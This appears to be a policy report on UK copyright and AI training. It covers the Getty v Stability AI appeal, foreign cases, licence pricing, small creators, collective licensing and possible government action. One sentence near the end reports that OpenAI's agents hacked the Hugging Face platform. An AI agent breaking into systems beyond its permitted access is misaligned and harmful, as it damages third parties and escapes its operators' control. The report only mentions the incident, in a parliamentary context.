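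Popple and Acton described the Court of Appeal as fairly friendly to intellectual property owners but thought it would consider these wider consequences. They expected Stability to argue again that only a physical object can be an "article". If the court accepts that, Getty could lose even if it is right about infringing copies.

The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Popple and Acton said that decisions usually come one to two months after a hearing, which would put this one between mid-December and mid-January, although such an unusual case could take longer. The losing side could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

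### What the appeal cannot settle

The Court of Appeal will not decide whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of its training images, because Getty did not make that claim at trial. Another rights holder could still argue that a model contains a memorised version of its work. A rights holder who proved this about a model that people download in Britain might win even under the High Court's narrower test.

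A Getty win would also not clearly cover models that people use over the internet. Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when users download the model. In the web version, the weights stay on servers abroad and British users receive only the pictures. Popple and Acton thought the web version would presumably not infringe, which would give Stability a way round an unfavourable ruling.

Many of the best-known commercial models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are available only as online services. Their developers could therefore face little risk from the appeal if they run the models abroad. A developer that ran its model in a British data centre would have to bring the weights into the country, so a Getty win could discourage companies from using the data centres that the government wants to attract.

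Companies that let people download their models would be the most exposed, possibly along with their British customers. Section 23 of the Act also covers a business that possesses an infringing copy if the business knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. A London startup that downloads an open model and adapts it for solicitors could face a claim over works that someone else copied abroad. The startup would be easier to sue than the original developer, though less able to pay.

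A ruling that the weights can be an infringing copy would not by itself make Stability liable. A right holder would still have to show that it owns the relevant rights, that the developer used its works and that the developer had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy. The ruling would also leave Getty's abandoned claims undecided.

### Cases in the United States and Europe

Mrs Justice Smith said that Getty might be able to bring its training claim in the country where Stability trained the model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty is already suing Stability in the United States. If British law offers no remedy for training abroad, right holders will depend largely on foreign courts.

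| Case | Result so far | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (US) | Training a competing legal research tool was not fair use | New ruling against Ross around the start of October 2026 |
| *Bartz v Anthropic* (US) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settlement worth $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v Meta* (US) | Training was fair use on the evidence the authors presented | Trial court ruling from June 2025 |
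| *Andersen v Stability AI* (US) | No ruling on fair use | Main hearing in September 2027 |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* (Germany) | OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics | First-instance ruling from November 2025 |
| *Like Company v Google* (EU) | An adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for its chatbot's answers | No judgment reported |

American trial judges have reached different results partly because the facts were different. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was highly transformative, meaning that it used them for a very different purpose from the original. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But he did not excuse the company for storing more than 7 million pirated books (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5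 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

That figure is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Anthropic was paying to settle piracy claims after a court had ruled in its favour on training. A developer that gets its copies lawfully could avoid a similar payment. The settlement also left out many British authors, because it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. An author of an unregistered foreign work can still sue in the United States but generally has to prove a financial loss, because the fixed damages that make American cases expensive for developers are available only for registered works.

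Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. He found their evidence of harm weak but suggested that authors could often win with better evidence, particularly evidence that a model might flood the market with books that compete with the ones it was trained on. The ruling is therefore much less reassuring for developers than Meta's win suggests.

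Ross Intelligence lost because it had used Thomson Reuters' editorial material to build a competing product. A judge ruled against it in February 2025, and Ross appealed to a federal appeals court. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* describes the new ruling, which presumably came from that court. If so, it carries more weight than the other American decisions, although it does not bind the California courts that ruled for Anthropic and Meta. Ross's tool found passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text, so developers of generative models can argue that their case is different.

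The American litigation is moving more slowly than the government expected in March. In September a judge postponed the main hearing in the artists' case against Stability, Midjourney and two other companies to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reports that right holders also filed new AI cases in October. The US Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether AI training is fair use.

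The German case is more relevant to Getty's argument. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI* contrasts the Munich court's finding of infringement with the High Court's decision. The Munich court ruled that a model's memorisation of the lyrics counted as copying, which the EU's data mining exception did not allow. A British court does not have to follow that ruling, but a right holder who persuaded it to accept the same reasoning would fill the gap left by Getty's concession. That argument would be easier to make for the words of a famous song, which appear on many websites, than for a photograph that appears on one.

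In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of a news article. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such answers infringe copyright and whether the data mining exception covers training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. The court often follows its advisers but does not have to. Even if it follows this one, a developer might respond by preventing its chatbot from repeating articles, which would cost less than licensing every article used in training.

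### What a developer would pay for a UK licence

A developer that has already trained its model can still have two reasons to pay. A licence may remove the risk of a legal claim, and it may provide material that the developer could not otherwise get. The most it should be willing to pay a right holder is:

**(chance of losing a claim × cost of losing) + value of the extra access**

Suppose a British picture library offers a developer a licence that covers past training and includes well-captioned files. Suppose also that access to the files is worth £1 million to the developer, and that losing a claim would cost it £20 million in legal costs, damages and changes to its product. Both figures are hypothetical, but Getty and Stability each spent more than £7 million, so the two sides' legal costs alone could account for over half of the £20 million.

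| Court of Appeal outcome | Model people can download: chance of losing | Highest price | Model hosted abroad: chance of losing | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment yet | 10% | £3 million | 3% | £1.6 million |
| Stability wins because the model contains no copy | 4% | £1.8 million | 2% | £1.4 million |
| Stability wins because an "article" must be physical | 2% | £1.4 million | 2% | £1.4 million |
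| Getty wins | 50% | £11 million | 5% | £2 million |

If Stability wins because its model contains no copy, downloadable models still carry some risk, since another right holder could try to prove that a model had memorised its work. A ruling that an article must be physical would remove most of that risk. In both columns I have left a 2% chance of losing on claims that the appeal does not affect, such as those about output. If Getty wins, the chance rises only to 50% because the picture library would still have to prove its case.

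The £11 million price also assumes that the developer keeps offering the model for download in Britain. If it could instead host the model abroad and lose £3 million of business, going without a licence would cost it £4 million, including £1 million in expected legal costs (5% of £20 million). Adding the £1 million value of access gives a new maximum price of £5 million.

If 20 picture libraries were in the same position, the most the developer would pay per licence would fall further. It would lose the £3 million only once, however many libraries sued. Its expected legal costs would be £20 million and the access would be worth another £20 million, so it would pay at most £43 million for all 20 licences. That is £2.15 million each, barely more than if it already hosted the model abroad. A Getty win could therefore raise prices much less than the headlines would suggest, except for developers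 whose business depends on letting people download their models.

American law could affect the price of a licence more than the London case. If the developer also had a 10% chance of losing a £20 million claim in the United States, and the licence covered that claim too, every price in the table would rise by £2 million. For a model hosted abroad, that increase is more than three times the difference in price between Stability winning and Getty winning in London.

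### Making sale in Britain depend on UK copyright

Parliament could require any model sold in Britain to comply with UK copyright law, wherever the developer trained it. The consultation's option 1 would have done this. When the government reported in March 2026, some respondents still wanted UK law to apply to models trained overseas.

Right holders argue that a company earning money from British customers should not escape British law by choosing where to put its servers. The present rule also disadvantages British developers, because a firm that trains in Manchester generally needs licences, while an American competitor can sell a similar model there without them. A rule based on sale would treat both alike and remove one reason for training abroad. It could also cover online services, which a win for Getty probably would not.

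The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including right holders' opt-outs. According to the Act's introductory text, this should apply wherever the provider trains the model. Lawyers disagree about how far that text can extend copyright law beyond Europe. The obligation is much easier to meet than a British licensing requirement would be, because the EU has an opt-out exception. Developers' continued supply of models in the EU therefore does not show that they would accept option 1.

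The government feared that developers would withhold or delay their models if Britain went further. Its March report said that any new enforcement measures must be proportionate, so that the country could still "access the latest technology and innovation". The concern is reasonable, although there is little evidence for it.

Developers of general-purpose models would find a strict version of the rule almost impossible to meet. Nobody can sell a licence for the whole web, and some copyright owners would refuse to license their work at any price. If any owner could get an injunction, one photographer could in theory keep a model trained on billions of works out of the UK. CMS similarly warned that if Getty had won, courts might have blocked any AI tool trained on a claimant's works. Developers would have good reason to stay away, and British businesses would lose tools that their foreign competitors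 could use.

Parliament could reduce this risk by allowing right holders to claim payment but not to block a model, or by applying the rule only to models trained after a certain date. It could also require developers to respect opt-outs, as the EU does, without requiring a licence for everything else. The versions of the rule that developers are most likely to accept give right holders the least control, but many right holders want the power to refuse and have spent two years opposing opt-outs.

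Any licensing condition would also depend on disclosure because, without it, a right holder would face the same problem with a foreign model that Getty faced with Stability's training. Parliament could introduce a disclosure duty first, which would give ministers better evidence of what the condition would cost.

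## Individual creators and small firms

The government promised in March to keep checking whether the licensing market works for individuals and small businesses. It expected direct deals to offer them little. Large right holders have big catalogues, can restrict access to them and can afford to sue, while an illustrator whose pictures appear on clients' websites may have none of these advantages. Small AI developers face a similar problem when they buy licences, and they are the firms most likely to need a UK licence.

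### What small right holders report

The most encouraging figure is the Independent Publishers' Guild's 39%, which is higher than the list of public deals would suggest. But it combines members that had licensed content to AI companies with members that were only in talks. It doesn't show how many had signed deals, what those publishers earned, or whether their authors received a share.

Small music companies reported less interest. In its response to the government's consultation in early 2025, the Association of Independent Music described approaches from "very few smaller AI developers". This was before Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, made its deals with Udio and ElevenLabs. But a later study, commissioned by the record labels' trade body, the BPI, also found little activity. Wieduwilt (2026) reports in *Nearly 300 AI licensing deals are signed* that only 16% of the UK's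 independent label members had started exploring AI licensing partnerships. That figure is low given that labels only had to have started exploring to be counted, although some may have left this to Merlin.

Individual creators seem to be further from the market. Several groups representing creators told the government that their members could not license work to AI companies at all. In a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), 77% did not know whether developers had used their work for AI training. Of those who knew developers had used it, only 7% had given permission, according to Publishers Weekly. If both percentages describe the same sample, fewer than 2% of respondents knew their work had been used and had agreed to it.

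In January 2026, five organisations representing authors, illustrators, musicians, photographers and actors pooled their surveys in a report called *Brave New World?*. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told a meeting in Parliament that the surveys dated from "a number of years", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). The surveys predate the government's March decision, so they cannot show how the market has changed since then. Surveys of creators are also better evidence of what people want than of how much licensing takes place, because an author may not know about a deal her publisher has made.

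Creators who own all the rights to their work are not guaranteed a licensing offer. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on 7,087 books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. OpenAI described the books as unpublished, but their authors had self-published them. These authors would not have had to share a licensing fee with a publisher, but they also had no publisher to negotiate one.

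### Who can give permission

Most published creators have signed contracts that affect who can license their work. The culture department (DCMS) and the Intellectual Property Office set out the general rules for freelancers in *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026). The table applies those rules to AI training, assuming that training needs permission and that no contract changes the usual position.

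| Work | Usual copyright owner | Whose permission a developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A news story by a staff reporter | The newspaper | The newspaper's |
| A picture that a client commissions from a freelance illustrator | The illustrator | The illustrator's |
| A textbook by two authors | Both authors | Both authors' |
| A recording of a song | Often a label for the recording and a songwriter or music publisher for the song | Both owners', and possibly the performers' |

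An illustrator's client may have an implied licence to use a drawing for the purpose it was commissioned for. A company that ordered a drawing for a cereal box could print it on the box, but would struggle to argue that it could also sell the drawing as training data.

A creator's contracts can affect who may license their work for AI training. If the creator assigns copyright, which requires a signed document, the new owner can generally license AI training without asking them. A creator can instead grant a licence, keeping ownership and allowing only the uses in the contract. For example, a novelist who licensed hardback, paperback and ebook editions would have a good case that the licence did not cover AI training.

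Broad wording in older contracts is harder to interpret. Suppose an author in 2005 gave a publisher "all electronic rights" or rights in media "now known or later invented". The publisher could argue that training is an electronic use, and the author could reply that neither of them had that use in mind. The Society of Authors' position would favour the author, because it treats training as a new right that authors keep unless they expressly grant it. A publisher with thousands of old contracts might have to check each one before offering its whole catalogue.

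A licence from a publisher that did not own the training right would not protect a developer against a claim by the author. Asking the author first is slower, but it makes the licence more valuable to the developer.

Some payments may not reach creators even when the contract is clear. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' collecting society, told the Lords committee that many announced agreements are deals for content, not copyright licences. Her example was Getty's partnership with Perplexity, which she said provided access to high-quality images and metadata. If a photographer's contract promises a share of copyright licence fees, an image library might argue that the share does not apply to a payment for delivering files.

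### The HarperCollins offer

HarperCollins reportedly asked authors to agree to AI training licences for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Both the price and the split are public, which is unusual. Authors could refuse, a choice that many creators' groups want and older contracts may not guarantee.

How much an author would keep from such an offer depends on other agreements. In the table, the $5,000 fee and the equal split come from HarperCollins, while the 15% commissions and the other circumstances are assumptions.

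| Circumstances | Publisher | Each author |
|---|---|---|
| One author, no agent | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| One author with an agent on 15% | $2,500 | $2,125 |
| Two authors with an agent on 15% | $2,500 | $1,062.50 |
| One author whose contract sets the fee against an unearned advance | $5,000 | Nothing immediately |
| One author, with the publisher limited to a 15% commission | $750 | $4,250 |

In the fourth case, the publisher keeps the author's $2,500 and counts it against the advance, which is money paid to the author before the book earns royalties. The author receives no cash but is closer to earning royalties. The last case is one version of the Society of Authors' proposal that publishers should take something like an agent's commission. It would pay the author 70% more than the equal split at no extra cost to the developer. Publishers could answer that they found the buyer, prepared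 the files and helped make the book worth licensing.

A payment of $2,500 would matter to many creators. Selhi told the committee that the artists she represents earn about £12,500 a year on average. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the payment would be about £1,900, or 15% of that income. But it would be for one title that a developer particularly wanted, and most creators have received no such offer.

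### Small developers as buyers

Small British developers mostly adapt models that other companies have built. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the Lords committee that specialised systems are "where the UK might win in the AI race". These firms may need only a small amount of high-quality material, such as legal commentary or medical images, which should make licensing easier for them than for a company that wants most of the web. But negotiating a licence can cost a small firm as much as a large one.

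Suppose a startup earning £1 million a year wants to license material from ten legal publishers. In this hypothetical, each negotiation costs it £15,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time, and each publisher asks for at least £50,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Cost of negotiating | Fees in the first year | Total as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate licences with minimum fees | £150,000 | £500,000 | 65% |
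| Ten separate licences for 5% of revenue in total | £150,000 | £50,000 | 20% |
| One collective licence for 5% of revenue | £15,000 | £50,000 | 6.5% |

The ten minimum-fee licences would cost a developer with revenue of £1 billion less than 0.1% of that revenue. Sharing revenue would help the startup, but each publisher would receive only £5,000 in the first year. If a publisher's own negotiating costs were also £15,000, it would lose money by agreeing, so small deals can fail even when neither side is greedy.

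Newton-Rex told the committee that Stability AI had licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company through a revenue-sharing deal while he worked there. The company could supply the whole catalogue in one deal, which ten small publishers acting separately could not do. Its share also depended on the product earning money, and a publisher might not want to take that risk with an unknown startup.

Ali told the committee that smaller right holders had been reluctant to license to startups because they were "holding out for deals with larger language models". Waiting might be sensible for an owner who expects to sell exclusive access, but an owner whom large developers never approach could lose money by it. techUK told the committee that small developers could not meet the demands of large content companies, while large developers often overlooked owners with smaller collections.

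The Open Source Alliance and the Startup Coalition warned the government of "walled gardens" of knowledge that only large companies could afford to enter. Exclusive contracts would be the clearest example, because a startup could not buy the material at any price.

These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. It comes mainly from organisations that want a copyright exception, and there appears to be no published count of British startups that asked for a licence and were refused or could not afford it. The survey of AI companies that officials promised in March could fill this gap if it covers what material firms tried to license, what price they were quoted and what they did if they didn't get a licence.

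Newton-Rex gave a different explanation for the lack of sales, telling the committee he was "very confident" that some British AI companies had put off licensing because ministers kept suggesting that the law was uncertain and might change. If he is right, small developers should have become more willing to buy licences since the government dropped its preferred option. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) still has no named customer for its AI licence, but this is weak evidence against his explanation because ministers are still considering other exceptions.

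### The government's working group

Before March 2026, one of the government's technical groups considered how well the licensing framework served smaller creators, according to Pinsent Masons. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in January that some independent creators sat on the groups (Parallel Parliament, *Copyright*, 2026).

In her March statement, recorded by UK Parliament, Liz Kendall asked the new working group only to consider whether the government should help small creators license their work, so the government could complete this work and still offer no help. In May, the government told the Lords committee that individuals and smaller right holders might need more support, but it was still planning to launch the group, Slaughter and May reported.

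On 27 August the government told supporters of Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* that it was "establishing" the group. The government does not appear to have announced any members, meetings or findings by early December.

Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray on 13 October to ask what the government was doing to support collective licensing, including for smaller and independent creators. She also asked which department was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government. She asked for a reply by 30 October, but none seems to be public.

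The November guide for freelancers is the most practical help so far. It advises them to agree ownership in writing, check contracts and make their licensing terms clear. This could prevent them from signing away rights by accident, but it will not find them buyers or change contracts they have already signed.

### What collective licensing could add

People who disagree about much else think collective licensing would help small right holders. In ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dinenage called it the best way to make sure they "don't get swallowed up". techUK thought it could pay smaller owners and give small developers easier access to data. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman argues in *Book Publishers and AI Licensing Deals* that AI companies want such large bodies of work that a blanket licence is the only feasible way for authors to earn money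 from training.

The Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi) says CLA's scheme is open to self-published authors who belong to ALCS. Writers may also prefer a collecting society to their publisher. ALLi describes a survey in which 81% of respondents would trust ALCS with an AI licensing agreement and 4% would trust their publisher. The respondents were probably ALCS members, who had already chosen to trust it with other payments, but the gap is still very large.

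The Lords committee wanted ministers to check whether collecting societies had enough resources to develop AI licences, and to help those that did not. The ISM, a musicians' body, asked the committee for minimum rates and a right to audit how developers used musicians' works. Minimum rates would protect musicians from a bad deal, but a rate set too high could deter the small developers who seem most interested in a shared licence.

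Collective licensing is unlikely to pay most authors much. OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp about £40 million a year. If CLA earned as much and passed it all to ALCS's 130,000 authors, with no deductions for publishers or running costs, each would receive about £308 a year. Paying each author £1,000 would take £130 million a year. Such small payments would fit the developers' argument that each work adds little to a model.

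Other collective licences have produced much more money. British collecting societies distributed over £2.5 billion in 2024–25 and represented more than 600,000 right holders, an average of roughly £4,200 each. Payments vary widely between a famous songwriter and an occasional contributor to a magazine, and some of the right holders are companies. Collective licensing can earn this much when many customers pay every year for many uses. Payments from AI licences would be small partly because of the low value of each work and partly because the licences have few known customers so far.

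A compulsory scheme would bring in more customers, but perhaps at a lower price. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) told Australia's prime minister in November that proposals including statutory and extended collective licensing would leave creators with a tiny fraction of their work's value. The coalition represents large businesses as well as individuals. A film studio that can negotiate for itself has more to lose from a fixed price than an illustrator who has never had an offer.

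Some creators also don't want to license their work for AI training at any price. CLA's opt-in scheme should let them refuse, but only if they still hold the right to license that use. A novelist who signed that right away years ago may have to rely on her publisher to ask her first.

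## What could lead the government to intervene

Ministers have not said what would lead them to intervene. In the March 2026 report, the UK government promised to "monitor the market as it develops" and to keep market-led licensing under review. It set no date for a decision, no target number of deals and no result that would count as failure. It does not appear to have set any since.

### A test for reforms

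The government came closest to setting a test for intervention on 27 August 2026, when it answered Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data. It said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes "are workable and support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy".

That condition applies to a proposed reform, not to the state of the market, so even if no developer had bought a collective licence by 2030, a minister could still say that no available reform met it. The condition is also hard to meet, because most of the proposed reforms would move money or control from one industry to the other. Developers could say that compulsory licensing does not support the AI sector, and publishers could say that a copyright exception does not support theirs.

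A disclosure duty might pass more easily. The government asked only that the information be "useful in practice" and the requirement "workable and proportionate". Parliament could also create the duty without changing what copyright law allows.

The Smart Fund, another long-running request from creators, suggests how long an open-ended review can last. Makers of phones and other devices would pay a small share of each sale into a fund for creators whose work people copy privately. The House of Commons culture committee recommended the scheme in 2024, and its chair discussed it in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview from September. More than 50 countries have similar schemes. The government has neither accepted nor rejected the idea, and says it needs more research on how people use their devices.

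Outsiders could check a threshold for AI licensing only if it had a measure and a date. For example, ministers could promise a disclosure Bill if fewer than eight of the ten largest developers followed the government's best practice within a year of its publication. Without such a commitment, right holders cannot show that the policy has failed, and developers do not know what they must do to avoid legislation.

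### New ministers and missed dates

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and a reorganisation of government left several departments with an interest in AI and copyright. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI and attends Cabinet. He works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to a committee chair's letter to him, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Lisa Nandy is still culture secretary, but her department now also covers digital policy, as her title in Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows.

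The business department answered the petition, which suggests it leads on the subject. But nearly seven weeks later, Dinenage told the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, that it was still "unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility". No reply seems to be public. The uncertainty could delay legislation, because one minister has to propose a Bill and persuade colleagues to find time for it in Parliament.

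Narayan's appointment gave few clues about his views on copyright. The trade publication World IP Review headlined its report *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, though an appointment announcement is weak evidence of what a minister will do. In September, Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was writing about AI safety and security, so this was not a promise about copyright.

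Some of the dates that ministers set in March have passed.

| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Had not begun by 13 October, and no launch seems to have followed |
| Interim report on labelling AI-generated content | Autumn 2026 | No report seems to be public |
| Working pilot of the Creative Content Exchange | Summer 2026 | No announced opening |
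| Review of creator control and input transparency | No date | Under way in August, with no published findings |
| Working group on independent creators | No date | Government was still setting it up in August |

The review of creator control matters most for training data. In its August reply to the petition, the government said it was asking what information creators would find useful, what developers could reasonably provide and how disclosure could support licensing and enforcement. It had asked much the same questions in the consultation that opened in December 2024. But it also said the review would consider proposals such as a statutory duty, so legislation remains possible.

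Ministers met both deadlines that Parliament set in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but missed some that they had set themselves. The Act does not require them to report again.

### Developments that could change the policy

The government has named several developments it is watching, and its reasons for waiting suggest others. The table lists the two groups separately. None is an official trigger, and the entries in the last column are inferences from the problem each development would reveal.

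| Development | Have ministers said they are watching it? | Position in early December 2026 | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling on imported models | Yes | No judgment yet in Getty's appeal | A change to the rules on models trained abroad |
| Failure of voluntary disclosure | Yes, as a guide to "any future potential legislation" | No best practice published | A disclosure duty |
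| New laws abroad | Yes | Disclosure rules in force in the EU and California; Australia preparing a Bill | Similar British rules |
| Evidence that copyright holds back British AI | Yes | Survey results still to come | A narrower exception |
| Small creators left out | Partly; they promised a working group | No announced members or findings | Help for collecting societies, or a right to payment |
| Collective licences without buyers | Inferred from the promise to monitor the market | The Copyright Licensing Agency has named no customer for its AI licence | Depends on why developers are not buying |
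| Pressure in Parliament | Inferred from the events of 2025 | Two committee chairs are pressing for action | New deadlines, or a disclosure duty |

Either result in Getty's appeal could lead to calls for legislation. If Stability AI wins, right holders will ask Parliament to stop developers from avoiding UK copyright law by training abroad, and ministers will find it harder to say that the courts might do so instead. If Getty wins, companies that let people download their models will probably ask Parliament to narrow the import rules, with support from British startups that adapt those models. But a further appeal to the Supreme Court would give ministers a reason to wait longer.

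Ministers cannot judge whether voluntary disclosure has failed until the government publishes the best practice that developers are supposed to follow. If it does so in spring 2027 and gives developers a year to respond, ministers would have no results to judge before spring 2028, and Parliament would need more time to pass a law. Right holders can reasonably answer that Britain has already tried a voluntary approach, because the previous government's attempt to agree a code collapsed.

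A lack of buyers for collective licences would be harder to interpret. Developers may think the price is too high, in which case they can go to the Copyright Tribunal. They may want a larger catalogue, which extended collective licensing (ECL) could provide. Or they may train abroad and see no need for permission, in which case neither remedy would help much. Officials could find out why by asking companies that enquired about a licence but did not buy one.

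The government already expects direct deals to do little for small creators, so the case for helping them depends less on future events. The government's working group could therefore start with possible remedies, such as funding to help collecting societies develop licences.

Evidence from businesses that use AI could push policy in the other direction. The UK government wrote in March that it did not know how copyright affects these businesses, particularly as autonomous agents become more common. An agent planning a holiday might copy text from 50 websites in a few minutes. If businesses showed that copyright made ordinary tasks like this too risky, ministers would have a better case for a narrower copyright exception. Publishers would reply that they can charge for this use, and several already license their articles for AI search.

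### Pressure in Parliament

The two committee chairs have kept pressing the government since the change of prime minister. Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, asked him to look at the conclusions of her House of Lords committee, which included a disclosure duty. Dinenage told the authors' collecting society ALCS that Britain was "no further forward than we were two years ago" and that, without regulation, the government had left industry to sort it out. She welcomed the early licensing deals, but they had not persuaded her that ministers should stay out of the market.

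Committees cannot make ministers legislate, though they can embarrass them. The petition had also attracted only modest support while it was open. The version on Parliament's website that records the August reply shows 10,463 signatures, above the 10,000 that require a government response but below the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

The Lords had more influence in 2025 because they had a Bill to amend, and a Bill on AI safety could give them another chance. In the House of Commons letter, the science committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether the government was considering new legal requirements after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. An AI safety Bill might already require developers to keep records of how they build their models, which would make an amendment on training data easier to write.

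The government could again use its Commons majority to remove such an amendment. Last time, peers secured reporting duties but not the disclosure duty, so they might do better with a smaller request, such as a date for the government's decision or a second report on the licensing market.

### What ministers can do without a new Act

Issuing guidance would take the least legal effort. The Intellectual Property Office could explain when companies need a licence to train or fine-tune a model in Britain, and how the exception for non-commercial research applies to a university model that a company later sells. Courts would not have to follow the guidance, but it could still influence companies that have delayed buying licences because they think the law is unclear. Ed Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that some companies had done this. Guidance would have little effect on a developer that trains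 in the United States.

Ministers could also authorise an extended collective licensing (ECL) scheme under powers they already have, but only if a collective management organisation applies. None has publicly applied to run one for AI. The government could encourage an application by explaining how it would judge whether an organisation represents enough right holders, or by helping with the cost of finding and paying right holders who are not members.

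### The competition authority and Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has intervened in one part of this market without any change to copyright law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can set rules for companies with "strategic market status", which broadly means substantial and lasting power in a digital market that matters to other businesses. It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

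The CMA's June 2026 ruling is meant partly to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI summaries while still appearing in its search results.

The ruling could affect prices. Suppose a newspaper earns £4 million a year from readers who arrive through Google search and loses £500,000 a year because AI summaries answer some readers' questions. If it can refuse the summaries only by leaving search, refusing costs it £3.5 million a year overall, so it will let Google use its articles for free. If it can refuse and stay in search, it should want at least £500,000 a year before it agrees.

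That minimum assumes that readers come back when the newspaper refuses. They may not if Google can write the same summary from a competitor's article, and the newspaper might then accept much less.

The ruling gives publishers a choice but does not set a price, though the 2024 Act contains a way to settle one. The CMA would first have to require Google to offer fair and reasonable payment terms. If Google broke that requirement and other remedies failed, the CMA could ask Google and the publisher to each make a final offer, then choose one of the two. Because the CMA cannot pick a figure in between, both sides have a reason to make a moderate offer.

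Competition law can address only part of the wider dispute. The June ruling covers only Google, and only because of its power in search, so it does not help a novelist whose book OpenAI downloaded from a pirate site. The CMA could designate other AI companies as it did Google, but it would have to investigate each one and show that it had lasting market power. The CMA also makes these decisions independently, so ministers cannot use it to carry out a copyright policy. Still, the ruling is the clearest example so far of a British public body strengthening publishers' position in AI negotiations.

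### What would need an Act of Parliament

A disclosure duty would almost certainly need new legislation, but it would interfere less with existing deals than the other measures that need it, because right holders and developers would still agree their own prices. Parliament would have to decide how much detail to require, which firms to exempt and who should enforce the duty. The UK government said in March that it would consider the case for a regulator if it introduced legislation on transparency. It also left open the option of regulating technical tools. For example, a law could require crawlers to identify themselves truthfully, which would make it easier for websites to block or charge them.

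A narrower exception might need only a short amendment to the 1988 Act, though its scope would be hard to define. The government would also have to comply with the Berne Convention, which limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's interests.

Waiting could make an exception harder to defend under that legal test. When nobody sold licences for AI training, a government could argue that an exception would not interfere with the normal ways that authors earn money. That argument becomes weaker as publishers and record labels sign more licences, because an exception would then replace an existing market.

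Statutory licensing would take the most work, because somebody would have to set a rate, collect the money and divide it among millions of owners. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that such a licence for AI training would break several international copyright treaties, which Britain has also signed. In its November letter to Australia's prime minister, the coalition also objected to a fund only for Australians, because it thought foreign rights holders were entitled to equal treatment. A fund reserved for British creators would face the same objection.

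Equitable remuneration would be a smaller step, because companies could still negotiate licences. It would suit a government that was satisfied with the deals but worried that performers, directors and authors were getting too little of the money.

### India's compulsory licence

India has published the most detailed recent plan for statutory licensing. A government committee formed in April 2025 considered a free exception, which large technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators preferred. It rejected both. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) describes the alternative that the committee put forward that December:

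1. A developer may train on any work it has lawfully accessed. Owners cannot opt out, so the developer does not have to find them or negotiate.
2. The developer completes a form with details of the datasets it used.
3. Once it starts to sell the AI product, it pays a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue into a central fund.
4. A new non-profit body, which the government would designate, shares the money among creators, including those who do not belong to a collecting society.

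The scheme would help universities and startups, which would pay nothing until they had a product to sell. But the new body might struggle to share out the money, because a list of datasets might not show which authors' books they contained.

Charging developers a percentage of their worldwide revenue would cause trouble if other countries copied the idea. If the rate were 1%, a developer with revenue of £20 billion would owe India £200 million a year, even if it earned little there. If 30 countries adopted the same rule, it would owe 30% of its revenue. A British scheme would probably have to use UK revenue instead. At 1%, developers would need British sales of £13 billion a year to raise £130 million, which would pay each of ALCS's 130,000 authors £1,000 before any costs and leave nothing for musicians, artists or publishers.

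India does not seem to have adopted the plan. The Digital Creators Coalition says the US government, the creative industries and technology companies all opposed it, and India "has not moved forward". The coalition was campaigning against similar ideas in Australia, so it had an interest in presenting the plan as a failure. India may also just be taking a long time.

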